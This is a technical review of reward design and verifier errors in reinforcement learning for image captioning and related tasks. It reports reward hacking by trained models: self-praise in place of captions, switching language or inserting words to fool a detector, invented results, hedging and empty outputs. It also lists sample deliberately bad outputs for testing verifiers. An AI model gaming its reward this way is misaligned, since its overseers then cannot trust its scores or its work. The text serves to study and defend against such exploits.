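CCCaption doesn't need a reference caption. Its completeness reward, *R*_comp, is question-based, as in CapRL. For correctness, a program splits the caption into short statements *q*₁ to *q*_n, and a vision-language model *M* compares each with the image *x* and gives it a score between 0 and 1:

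$$R_{\mathrm{corr}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x, q_i), \qquad R = 0.05\,R_{\mathrm{comp}} + 0.95\,R_{\mathrm{corr}}$$

The weights look lopsided, which Tang and colleagues explain by the rarity of hallucinations. In GRPO, a term's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies within a group of captions. In an invented example, completeness has a standard deviation of 0.30, while correctness has one of only 0.02 because most statements are true. After weighting, the standard deviations are 0.015 and 0.019, so the two terms have about the same influence. A designer should therefore measure each term's standard deviation before choosing its weight.

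The correctness check covers at most five claims per caption. If a caption makes 40 claims, four of them false, a random sample of five misses all four 57% of the time. The checker is Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model the policy started from, so it probably shares many of the policy's misreadings and would accept the resulting false claims.

Tang and colleagues trained the model with each reward alone and with both together. In the table, completeness is the reader's accuracy on Prism, and correctness is the statement-level score.

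| Training reward | Completeness, ChartQA | Completeness, OCRBench | Correctness, ChartQA | Correctness, OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.00 | 50.16 | 64.53 | 82.32 |
| Completeness only | 74.56 | 47.90 | 65.84 | 81.93 |
| Correctness only | 71.60 | 40.45 | 68.11 | 83.55 |
| Both | 75.12 | 55.34 | 66.72 | 83.09 |

With the correctness reward alone, the reader's accuracy on OCRBench fell by almost ten points, presumably because the captions left out text that was hard to read. The combined reward improved completeness more than the completeness reward alone on both datasets. This may be because false details mislead the reader, but the results have no error bars. Over nine datasets, the combined reward raised completeness from 50.05 to 52.80 and correctness only from 70.19 to 70.57, so it mainly added detail while keeping the share of true statements about the same.

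To make the list of image facts more complete, the method uses questions written by four large vision-language models. A program collected about ten questions per image for 44,000 images, continuing until the questions were varied enough. Training on them gave an average completeness of 45.94 across four datasets, compared with 44.07 for questions from a single model and 43.25 for the untrained model. At each step, training favours questions that some captions in a group answer and others don't.

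### Criteria written for each image

*RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a rubric of checks before training starts. Five vision-language models from different families describe each image, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also writes the rubric. It receives the image, the five descriptions and a caption from the untrained policy, and treats a detail as correct only if at least three of the five models mention it. For each detail that the policy's caption missed or got wrong, it writes a pass-or-fail criterion, such as whether the caption reports the words "24 CARROT CAKE" on a cake.

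Each criterion *m* has a weight *w*_m of 3 for a critical failure, such as a misidentified main subject, 2 for an important gap and 1 for a minor one. If *y*_m is 1 when the caption passes and 0 when it fails, the reward is

$$G = \frac{\sum_m w_m\,y_m}{\sum_m w_m}$$

Suppose the untrained policy wrongly called the nearest bicycle blue, left out the parking sign and described the puddle vaguely, and the criteria for these three errors have weights of 3, 2 and 1. A new caption that gets the colour right and describes the puddle clearly, but still omits the sign, earns (3 + 1)/6, or 0.67.

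During training, a text-only model with 7 billion parameters checks the caption against the criteria. This takes little compute, and a 72-billion-parameter judge with vision gave almost the same win rate (68.4%, compared with 68.6% for the smaller model). Writing the descriptions and criteria for 50,000 images cost about $628, or 1.3 cents per image.

The text-only judge is told to fail a caption that hallucinates details not found in the rule. Without the image, it can't tell an invented detail from a true one that the rule doesn't mention. The criteria also describe the faults of the untrained policy, so they won't cover new faults it may develop during training, such as inventing spectators. Huang and colleagues leave rewriting the criteria during training to future work because it would cost much more and slow down every step.

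For each of 500 held-out images, GPT-4.1 picked the better of two captions, one from the trained model and one from its starting model. The table shows how often the trained model won for each training reward. A model no better than its starting point would win 50% of the time.

| Training reward | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with a reference caption | 59.6% | 54.0% |
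| Judge rating without a reference | 66.2% | 64.0% |
| Judge rating with a reference | 67.2% | 7.8% |
| RubiCap's criteria | 70.8% | 68.6% |

When the reward was a judge's rating from 0 to 10, made with a reference caption, the smaller model learned to write praise for its own captions. On most test images it wrote something like "This image description is absolutely correct and complete" and didn't describe the image. The judge gave such text high scores even though it had both the image and the reference caption. Specific criteria block this exploit, because self-praise doesn't meet a criterion such as reporting the words on a cake. At 7 billion parameters, the model didn't collapse into self-praise, and RubiCap's lead over ratings with a reference is 3.6 points, only about 1.2 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent.

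Fitting the criteria to each image matters more than dividing the score into parts. Four fixed criteria, including clarity and conciseness, gave the smaller model a win rate of 55.6%, compared with 67.6% for image-specific criteria. Criteria from one model's descriptions gave 58.2%, and criteria from three models' descriptions gave 65.2%. Severity weights raised the win rate from 64.0% to 66.4%, but this gain may be noise, because the final configuration's own win rate ranges from 66.4% to 69.0% across the paper's five comparisons.

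The paper's blind ranking did not support the worry about unlisted hallucinations. GPT-5.4 scored five captions per image without knowing their sources, and the 7-billion-parameter RubiCap model had the lowest hallucination penalty. The comparison included captions refined from human descriptions and captions from a 72-billion-parameter model. This evaluation also relies on a model to interpret the image, although Huang and colleagues got the same overall winner with three other judges.

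### Differences from a reference caption

*ClaimDiff-RL* uses a reference caption to find claims to check, then checks them against the image. A vision-language model, the judge, receives the image, the policy's caption *A* and a reference caption *B* that another model wrote. It lists the concrete differences between the captions, such as "blue bicycle" in one and "red bicycle" in the other. For each difference, it decides whether the image supports *A*, *B*, both or neither, and records any error in either caption. The error types are free text, so the judge can report a misread sign or the wrong camera angle as well as a missing object.

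Each error also gets a severity level. Level 3 is for false claims, level 2 for missing or incomplete details, and level 1 for misjudged style or mood. Hallucinations and omissions therefore appear in the same list but carry different penalties.

The four designs treat unexpected details differently.

| Method | What it scores | A true detail that the reference material lacks | A false detail that nobody anticipated |
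|---|---|---|---|
| SC-Captioner | Changes between two versions, compared with a reference caption | Can lose reward | Loses reward if it is an added object or attribute |
| CCCaption | Up to five statements compared with the image, plus stored questions | Gains reward if checked | Loses reward if checked and recognised as false |
| RubiCap | Criteria written before training | Usually no effect | Usually no effect |
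| ClaimDiff-RL | Differences from a reference caption, compared with the image | Not an error | Loses reward if the judge lists it and reads the image correctly |

To calculate the reward, a program adds up the severity weights of each caption's errors. Call the totals *E*_A for the policy's caption and *E*_B for the reference. If *D* is the number of differences and *W* the largest severity weight, the relative reward is

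$$R_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{E_A - E_B}{W D},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where the clamp limits the fraction to the range from −1 to 1. The reward is above 0.5 when the policy's errors weigh less than the reference's. The other version, which the paper calls actor-only, ignores the reference's errors:

$$R_{\mathrm{policy}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{W D}$$

This policy-only reward still depends on the reference caption, because the reference affects which differences the judge lists and therefore the value of *D*.

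If the judge finds no differences, both versions return a fixed neutral reward. Returning 1 would give a short or noncommittal caption a perfect score just because there was nothing to compare. But in the policy-only version, a neutral value below 1 means that a caption that exactly matches a flawless reference gets a lower reward than one that differs from it in some harmless way.

A policy can also avoid clear errors by hedging, as in "a blue or red bicycle". The judge has instructions to count this as an error when the image is clear. A program then applies a further penalty to the whole reward:

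$$R \leftarrow R\,\exp\big(-0.1\,\max(0,\ n_{\mathrm{amb}} - n_{\mathrm{free}})\big)$$

Here *n*_amb is the number of hedging phrases, such as "possibly", "appears", "about" or "hard to tell", and *n*_free is the number allowed without penalty, one per 90 words. A 200-word caption with five hedges has three too many, so it keeps e^(−0.3), or 74%, of its reward.

Hedging phrases made up 0.89% of the words in the trained model's captions with the penalty and 1.75% without it. Hallucinations and omissions barely changed. The program counts phrases without using the image, so it also penalises a caption that says "about five" when the photograph is too blurred for an exact count, even though the judge's instructions make an exception for unclear images.

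### How true but trivial details raise the reward

In the next example, which is invented, the judge has found five differences between two captions of the bicycles. The example uses the default weights from *ClaimDiff-RL*, which are 1, 1.25 and 1.6 for the three severity levels. Its conclusions follow from the formulas, not from an experiment in the paper.

| Difference | Policy's caption | Reference caption | Policy's error | Reference's error |
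|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest bicycle | Blue | Red | 1.6 | 0 |
| Mood of the scene | Gloomy, in bright sunshine | Cheerful | 1 | 0 |
| Puddle | Mentioned | Left out | 0 | 1.25 |
| Wall | "Brick" | "Masonry" | 0 | 0 |
| Viewpoint | "From the side" | "At eye level" | 0 | 0 |

The weighted errors are 2.6 for the policy and 1.25 for the reference, and *WD* is 1.6 × 5, or 8. The rewards are

$$R_{\mathrm{rel}} = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{2.6-1.25}{8} = 0.416, \qquad R_{\mathrm{policy}} = 1 - \frac{2.6}{8} = 0.675$$

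Now suppose the policy keeps both errors and adds five true but trivial details, for instance that the bicycles have wheels and the wall is upright. If the judge lists these as five more differences with no error on either side, *D* doubles to 10. The policy-only reward rises to 1 − 2.6/16, or 0.84. The relative reward rises less, from 0.416 to 0.458.

The relative reward is more vulnerable if the judge treats the missing trivia as omissions by the reference. Each omission adds 1.25, so the reference's weighted errors rise from 1.25 to 7.5 and the relative reward becomes 0.653. The policy then appears to beat the reference, though its longer caption is no more accurate about anything important.

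Dividing by a fixed number instead of *D* would stop trivial differences from reducing the weight of the policy's errors. The judge could still count missing trivia against the reference, so it would also need a rule to ignore details that no reader would want. The paper says the judge treats repetition as an error, which would help against some kinds of padding, but the published prompt contains no such rule.

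The experiments don't show clear signs of this exploit. The policy-only reward, which is easier to dilute, produced shorter captions than the relative reward. The relative reward produced the longest captions, but they did better on tests of counting and spatial relations, so at least some of the extra text was useful. All the training runs, including those with ratings, got worse after about 200 steps, and the paper reports results at that point.

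### Hallucinations against omissions

The failed rating runs in CapRL used small judges, which left open whether a stronger judge would help. *ClaimDiff-RL* tested ratings from Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, the judge it also used for claim differences. The policy, Qwen3-VL-32B, was first trained to imitate Gemini's captions and then with GRPO on 10,000 images. The table shows the policy's average F1 on the captioning benchmark Capability, its F1 for the number of objects, and its average on five question-answering benchmarks.

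| Training reward | Captioning, average F1 | Number of objects, F1 | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 69.5 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| Rating without a reference | 65.8 | 31.1 | 60.1 |
| Rating with a reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 61.3 |
| Claim differences, policy-only | 69.3 | 45.6 | 60.7 |
| Claim differences, relative | 71.5 | 49.8 | 63.5 |

Both kinds of rating quickly reduced hallucinations, but they did so by making captions much shorter and causing them to omit more of the important facts, especially when the judge had no reference caption. The training reward rose throughout, so the loss of detail could not be detected from it.

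The rating prompts contributed to this result. They told the judge to penalise hallucination more than omission and not to reward length, and a policy can satisfy both instructions by writing less. A different prompt might have produced longer captions, but without separate counts of hallucinations and omissions, a designer can only guess how strongly the judge will apply such instructions.

With claim differences, the designer sets the trade-off by choosing the severity weights. The next table shows the average number of errors per caption on 160 images with human-written references, after training with the relative reward and no hedging penalty.

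| Weights for levels 1, 2 and 3 | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 (default) | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Moving from equal weights to the default removes 0.58 hallucinations per caption and adds 0.27 omissions. The change is worthwhile unless an omission is more than about twice as harmful as a hallucination. Moving to the strongest weights removes another 0.28 hallucinations and adds 0.16 omissions, which is a slightly worse trade-off. People writing descriptions for blind users and people labelling training data could reasonably choose different rows.

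The figures may not be precise enough to guide small adjustments to the weights. Between the last two rows, the ratio of the level 3 penalty to the level 2 penalty rises only from 1.28 to 1.33, yet hallucinations fall by 17.5%. Part of that fall could be variation between training runs.

### One model as writer, judge and examiner

Gemini-3-Pro-Preview wrote both the captions that the policy first imitated and the references for reinforcement learning. It also gave the rewards and counted the hallucinations and omissions on the 160 test images. If it consistently misreads some kind of detail, the policy can learn the same mistake and the test will not reveal it.

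To check Gemini's counts, three human experts examined about 300 of its labels, from about 100 captions, and judged 87% of the labels correct. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 repeat the test on 480 captions, 160 from each of three models. The rank correlation between Gemini's and GPT-5.2's counts per caption was 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for omissions.

An accuracy of 87% is reasonable for comparing averages over many captions, but the experts only assessed errors that Gemini had reported, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors Gemini missed. The low correlation for omissions is less surprising, since two careful people might also disagree about which missing details are important. Still, it means the omission counts in the severity table are less certain than the hallucination counts.

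GPT-5.2 also agreed with Gemini less on captions written after reinforcement learning. For hallucinations, the correlation was 0.65 on captions from the imitation-trained model and about 0.45 on captions from the two models trained with claim differences. *ClaimDiff-RL* suggests that the remaining errors were subtler and therefore harder to judge. Training may also have removed the errors Gemini detects and left the ones it misses. To distinguish these explanations, people would have to search the captions for errors that Gemini had not listed.

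The paper concludes that its main findings don't depend on a single judge, but its check with GPT-5.2 didn't include the models trained on ratings. The evidence that ratings increased omissions therefore comes from Gemini's counts, the shorter captions and the lower benchmark scores. The question-answering benchmarks are more independent evidence that the relative reward helped, although they don't measure captions.

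The reference caption also affects which errors the judge finds. When Gemini judged the same captions from the relative-reward model without the human references, it reported 0.97 hallucinations per caption instead of 1.52, and 0.44 omissions instead of 0.80. During training, the reference came from Gemini, and the policy had already learned to imitate Gemini's captions. If both captions mention four bicycles when there are five, the judge has no difference to list, and the policy is not penalized for the wrong count.

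## Measuring the verifier's errors before training

Before training, a designer can estimate how often a verifier errs by comparing its verdicts with those of people who see the images. These people also have to check outputs the verifier found nothing wrong with, which the experts who checked Gemini's labels for *ClaimDiff-RL* did not do.

### Labelling the policy's own outputs

The audit samples the policy's outputs on the training questions, using the same prompt and settings as in training. Many of a verifier's weak points show up even before training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied code-writing models rewarded by tests, some of which let faulty programs pass. Three unrelated models already produced the same characteristic faulty programs before training, and the tests then rewarded them.

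Annotators answer each question from the image first, and only then judge the policy's output. They shouldn't know the verifier's verdict or the stored answer, since either could influence them. The designer then computes two rates for each type of question:

$$a = \frac{\text{right outputs accepted}}{\text{right outputs}}, \qquad b = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{wrong outputs}}$$

The false acceptance rate is *b* and the false rejection rate is 1 − *a*. (In the tests with blank images, the same letters stood for a policy's accuracy with and without the image.) The next table shows an invented audit of 900 outputs.

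| Question type | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | *a* | *b* | *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 198 of 200 | 1 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Colours | 170 of 200 | 4 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Chart values | 117 of 120 | 27 of 180 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| All | 485 of 520 | 32 of 380 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The totals don't show two problems with the verifier. It rejects too many correct colours, probably because of wording, and accepts too many wrong chart values, probably because its tolerance is too wide. These problems need opposite repairs, even though the difference between *a* and *b* is almost the same for colours and chart values.

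The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is a different quantity from *b*. For chart values it is 27 of 144, or 19%, and it would fall if the policy became more accurate, even with the same verifier. A designer who labels separate samples of accepted and rejected outputs has to weight each sample by how common its verdict is before calculating *a* and *b*.

A verifier's error rate can depend on a question's difficulty as well as its type. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors, mostly on mathematics and code. They report that a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. On a sample of mostly easy questions, it would have looked nearly perfect.

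A caption is rarely just right or wrong, so the annotators mark its false claims and missing facts. The designer can then pair captions of the same image, one clearly better than the other, and count how often the verifier gives the worse one an equal or higher reward.

### Adding outputs that ought to fail

The designer then adds deliberately bad outputs, like the fake answers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The examples below are for the photograph of five bicycles.

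| Fault | Answer to "How many bikes are there?" | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "between four and six" | "A few bicycles, possibly red or blue" |
| List of options | "4, 5 or 6" | "Bicycles, scooters or motorcycles by a wall" |
| Empty praise | "This is the correct answer" | "A complete and accurate description" |
| Repetition | "4", written twenty times | One true sentence, written ten times |
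| Wrong image | The count from another photograph | The caption of another photograph |

Each type of fault needs its own acceptance rate. Merging these rates into *b* would be meaningless, because each fault's share of the test set depends on how many examples the designer wrote. For a caption, acceptance can mean a reward at least as high as that of the policy's ordinary caption for the same image. A count taken from another photograph may happen to be right, for example when both counts are 5, so the designer has to remove such cases.

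Gupta and Joshi report that, for judges of text, single symbols and generic openings such as "Thought Process:" raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. In another study they cite, an automated search for tokens that flip a judge's verdict pushed the rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Testing a hand-written list of such strings therefore gives only a lower limit on the false acceptance rate a policy might reach.

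### How random errors weaken the learning signal

Suppose the verifier accepts every right output with probability *a* and every wrong one with probability *b*, whatever the output looks like. If the policy's accuracy is *p*, its expected reward is

$$pa + (1-p)b = b + p(a-b)$$

Raising accuracy by one percentage point raises the expected reward by *a* − *b* points. With *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.05, the increase is 0.9 points, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. The constant term *b* has no effect in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward. Cai and colleagues derive the same linear relation, assuming that the error rates depend only on whether an output is right, not on anything else in it.

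Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to GRPO. The difference *a* − *b* is known in statistics as Youden's index. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage of a right output exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = pa + (1-p)b$$

At an accuracy of 0.6, the rates above reduce this gap from 2.04 to 1.83. On a question the policy gets right only 5% of the time, they reduce the gap from 4.59 to 3.07, and half of the outputs the verifier accepts are wrong.

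In their simplified model, accuracy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. If *a* is greater than *b*, accuracy rises toward 1, and errors only make it take longer. If the two are equal, nothing systematic happens, and if *b* is greater, the policy learns to be wrong. The model describes average behaviour on one prompt, has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and requires that the policy sometimes gets the answer right. In training runs on Python programming with artificial errors, the change from learning to unlearning occurred where the model predicts.

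A real run has a limited number of steps, so a delay can still lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi cite results from the programming experiments in which *a* − *b* was 0.3. The score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. Runs with the same *a* − *b* can therefore end with different scores, and false acceptances again lowered the score more.

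Measured error rates can help in choosing between verifiers. According to the same survey, a rule-based checker on a mathematics benchmark rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, so *a* − *b* was 0.90. A language model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones, so *a* − *b* was 0.50. When Cai and colleagues trained four models on mathematics, all four had lower average scores with rewards from a language model judge than with rule-based rewards. The smallest Qwen model scored 27.0 with the judge and 31.6 with rule-based rewards.

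If *a* and *b* are known, replacing each reward *R* with (*R* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*) corrects the average reward. GRPO's group normalisation would cancel this change, as it would PEARL's weight, so Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after normalisation. One correction requires only the false rejection rate, which they estimated during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. This correction raised the average score by 1.4 to 2.4 points over rule-based rewards alone.

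### Why a low average error rate is not enough

The derivation no longer holds when the policy can choose outputs that the verifier is especially likely to accept. With *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.05, an ordinary answer earns 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59 on average. A type of hedge that is never right but that the verifier accepts 80% of the time would earn 0.80. Its average advantage in GRPO would be about (0.80 − 0.59)/0.49, or +0.43, so training tends to make it more common.

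The hedge loses this advantage once the policy's accuracy reaches (0.80 − 0.05)/0.9, or 83%, because ordinary answers then also earn 0.80 on average. A hedge therefore has its largest advantage on questions the policy usually gets wrong. On questions with 5% accuracy, where the average reward is 0.095, even a hedge that the verifier accepts only 30% of the time earns more. The designer should compare the acceptance rate for each deliberate fault with the policy's average reward on the same type of question, rather than with *b*.

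An audit of ordinary outputs can easily miss this. Suppose one output in a thousand is such a hedge. In 1,000 outputs, about 400 are wrong and the verifier accepts about 20 of those, probably including the hedge, so the hedge has a negligible effect on *b*. A sample of 300 outputs has a 74% chance of containing no hedges (0.999³⁰⁰). But the training runs in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* used 256 rollouts per step for 500 steps, or 128,000 in total, which would include about 128 hedges even if they never became more common.

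Finding no false acceptances in 300 independent trials shows, with 95% confidence, only that the false-acceptance rate is below about 1%. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.01. For other sample sizes, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

Only wrong outputs count as trials, so at 60% accuracy, getting 300 trials takes about 750 labelled outputs for each question type. The wrong outputs should also come from different questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight rollouts for the same mathematics problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, 300 wrong outputs in groups of eight carry about as much information as 64 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to nearly 5%.

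A verifier whose true rate of accepting wrong outputs is below 1% can still accept a particular phrase every time, as long as that phrase makes up less than 1% of the wrong outputs in the audit. Testing 300 hedges on 300 different questions reveals much more about how the verifier handles hedges than labelling thousands of ordinary answers.

### What systematic errors did in training

A verifier's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it is triggered by something else in the text, such as a keyword or a number format. A policy can learn to cause or avoid only systematic errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compared the two kinds by adding errors to a perfect checker for sums such as "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756" and training two language models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters. The accuracies in the table come from Gupta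 and Joshi's survey, which gives 85.6% for training without errors.

| Error added to the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors of one kind, at a rate of 20% or 50% | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Slower learning; one model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted words that fooled the language detector |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops rising early |
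| Accepts close answers on only one side of the right one | Worse than accepting them on both sides |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops rising at 64.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

The verifier that accepted close answers only above or only below the correct value made fewer errors at the start than the two-sided one, but it did more harm. This was apparently because it pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate. For a chart question, such a verifier might accept values up to 10% too high but none that are too low.

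The two keywords had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Outputs with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, while outputs with "python" contained code that never ran, followed by an invented result. The study measures this with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give outputs containing the trigger. Common triggers with a negative value tended to cause collapse, while those with a positive value tended to halt progress. A hedge that is always wrong has a value of −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)), or −1.22 at an accuracy of 0.6.

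Systematic errors can harm training even when *a* is greater than *b* for every kind of output. In one of their mathematics experiments, Cai and colleagues set the false acceptance rate at 20% and the false rejection rate at 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. The average score fell from 20.3 before training to 17.6, even though *a* − *b* was 0.75 or 0.35, which should have allowed the policy to learn. The verdict depended on the exact text, so the verifier repeated any error it made whenever the policy gave the same answer to the same problem. When Cai and colleagues applied either of their corrections, the score rose above 31, so the rewards still contained enough information to learn from.

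Real leaks can be less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on new problems stayed about the same. But nearly half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated on tasks that a check before training could identify. The paper concludes that averages are too coarse for checking a reward.

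These experiments all used text, but *From Exploration to Exploitation* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to locate items in images of computer screens after corrupting some of the training labels. On one test with unfamiliar screens, ordinary GRPO scored between 37.7% and 41.4% across the noise levels. This suggests that either the errors did little harm to training or training had little effect on performance on this test. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), which trained agents with rewards from vision-language models, found that false acceptances lowered the final score more than false rejections did. Neither result shows how a captioning model would respond to a judge with a particular weakness.

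### Whether a rare exploit spreads

A hedge that appears in only one output in a thousand may not always spread during training, although the formula for expected reward suggests that it should. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that wrong rewards for sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect training over a limited time. The proof covers a single prompt, a simple class of policies and exact gradients. In this setting, an output's contribution to the update is proportional to its probability, so a rare output has almost no influence at first.

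The guarantee is too weak to cover the hedge for long. If *T* is the training time, *B* the largest length of a feature vector and Δ the largest reward error, the two trained policies differ by at most ε provided that the initial probability of the affected outputs is no more than

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

With ε = 0.05 and *B* = Δ = 1, a probability of 0.001 satisfies this condition only up to *T* = 0.46. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong output, accuracy can rise from 60% to about 65% in that time. The hedge may remain harmless for longer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

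Experiments give mixed evidence on whether rare errors do harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the rarer triggers with a negative conditional advantage became less common and did no damage. But the candidates made up 5% to 15% of outputs at the start, so even the rarest was about 50 times as common as the hedge. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that could be fooled by empty outputs. In ten runs training a policy on mathematics against this judge, each with a different random seed, five collapsed, most of them onto empty outputs within about 170 steps. Whether a run exploited the weakness seems to have depended on chance, and an audit can't predict that. A kind of bad output that earns more than the average reward is therefore a defect to repair, even if it is rare.

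Shang and colleagues also show that some wrong rewards help. If a mediocre output is much more likely than the best one at the start, a policy can settle on it and take very long to move away. Giving the mediocre output a low reward avoids this. They tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach both. When the two were about equally hard, both schemes usually worked.

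For photographs, this suggests that withholding reward from a true but vague phrase like "several bicycles" may help a policy that can sometimes count them. As with a strict gate, the policy must occasionally earn the full reward for this to work.

### Gains from rewards without information

If a verifier accepts outputs at random, *a* equals *b* and the theory predicts no learning. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), by Shao and colleagues, found large gains in this situation. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

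Researchers disagree about what causes the gains. The original paper attributes them to a limit in the update rule on how far each step can move the policy, which reinforces habits the model already has. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them to test problems in the model's earlier training data. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues for memorisation, based on changes inside the network. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the update rule's effect is too small to explain the gains, and reports gains in models from other families and with training data presumed to be uncontaminated.

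All of this work used text, mostly mathematics, but for image tasks too, a higher benchmark score after training doesn't show that the verifier rewarded the right outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparison runs with random rewards and with a reward for format alone, using more than one family of models. If a vision-language model gains almost as much from random rewards as from the verifier's rewards, the verifier contributed little to the improvement.

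### Wrong reference answers and ambiguous images

Some verifier errors come from the data, for example when the photograph shows five bicycles but the stored answer is 4. In GRPO these errors are systematic, because the verifier compares every rollout for the question with the same wrong answer. Suppose five of eight rollouts answer "5", two answer "4" and one answers "6". The two rollouts that answer "4" get an advantage of +1.73, and the five correct ones get −0.58. For this question *a* is 0 and *b* is positive, so training reinforces the mistake even if *a* − *b* is high across the whole dataset.

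If no rollout answered "4", all eight rewards would be 0 and the wrong label would do no harm. Wrong labels are therefore dangerous when they match mistakes the policy already makes. Gupta and Joshi report figures for a language model that learned mathematics using its own majority answers as labels. At the start, only 37% of these labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong label. Such matches are more likely for questions about images, since many have only a few plausible answers, and for yes-or-no questions a wrong answer always matches a wrong label.

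According to the same survey, when the wrong labels were the model's own wrong answers, mathematics scores fell by 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. About a sixth of the supposedly wrong labels turned out to be correct. A correction based on error rates failed even when it used the true rates, and only rechecking the labels helped.

Measured error rates vary widely between datasets. Gupta and Joshi cite annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database queries and wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. For images, the error rate of model-written labels was roughly 28% to 39% in VisPlay and roughly 72% in *LineupRL*. Human annotation is probably better, but Sarch and colleagues inspected only about 50 examples per dataset, which is too few to show that the error rate is below their limit of 5%. Even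 if all 50 are correct, the true rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence.

The audit can measure errors in the reference answers with little extra work, because the annotators have already answered each question without seeing those answers. Two people should recheck every disagreement and every apparent false acceptance, because when the verifier rarely errs, a few careless labels can account for much of the measured error rate. The designer can then record whether each error came from extraction, the comparison or the reference answer.

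Some questions have no single right answer. If a wall hides part of a row of bicycles, one careful person may count four and another five. Annotators need a separate label for such cases, and the designer should calculate the verifier's error rates with and without them. Suppose annotators mark 100 outputs as wrong and 20 as undecidable, and the verifier accepts 3 of the wrong outputs and 12 of the undecidable ones. The false acceptance rate is 3% if the designer leaves out the undecidable outputs, and 12.5% (15 of 120) if they count as wrong.

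Ambiguous images also complicate testing the verifier on hedged answers. "Four or five" is an evasion when all the bicycles are in plain view, but it is the best answer when one may be hidden. A verifier that rejects every range would train the policy to give exact counts that the image doesn't support. The designer can store the range as an acceptable answer for ambiguous images or leave them out of the training set.

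## Detecting and limiting exploitation during training

An audit before training tests the verifier on the policy's current outputs, but training changes those outputs. To measure what happens as they change, Yao and colleagues trained vision-language models on rewards with known weaknesses and used a much larger model as the oracle.

### Rewards for answering and refusing

In the main task, the policy receives an image and a request, and must answer benign requests and refuse risky ones. Yao and colleagues took the requests from public safety benchmarks and had a large model label each one as benign, risky or ambiguous. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, first to imitate reference responses and then with GRPO on 649 benign and risky requests. They also used a second task, answering questions about charts, to test whether the results hold beyond the first.

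The first reward, R1, searches the response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and compares the result with the request's label. R2 makes the same comparison but assigns smaller scores, shown here after weighting.

| Request | R1 for refusing | R1 for answering | R2 for refusing | R2 for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 | −1.25 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
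| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.25 |

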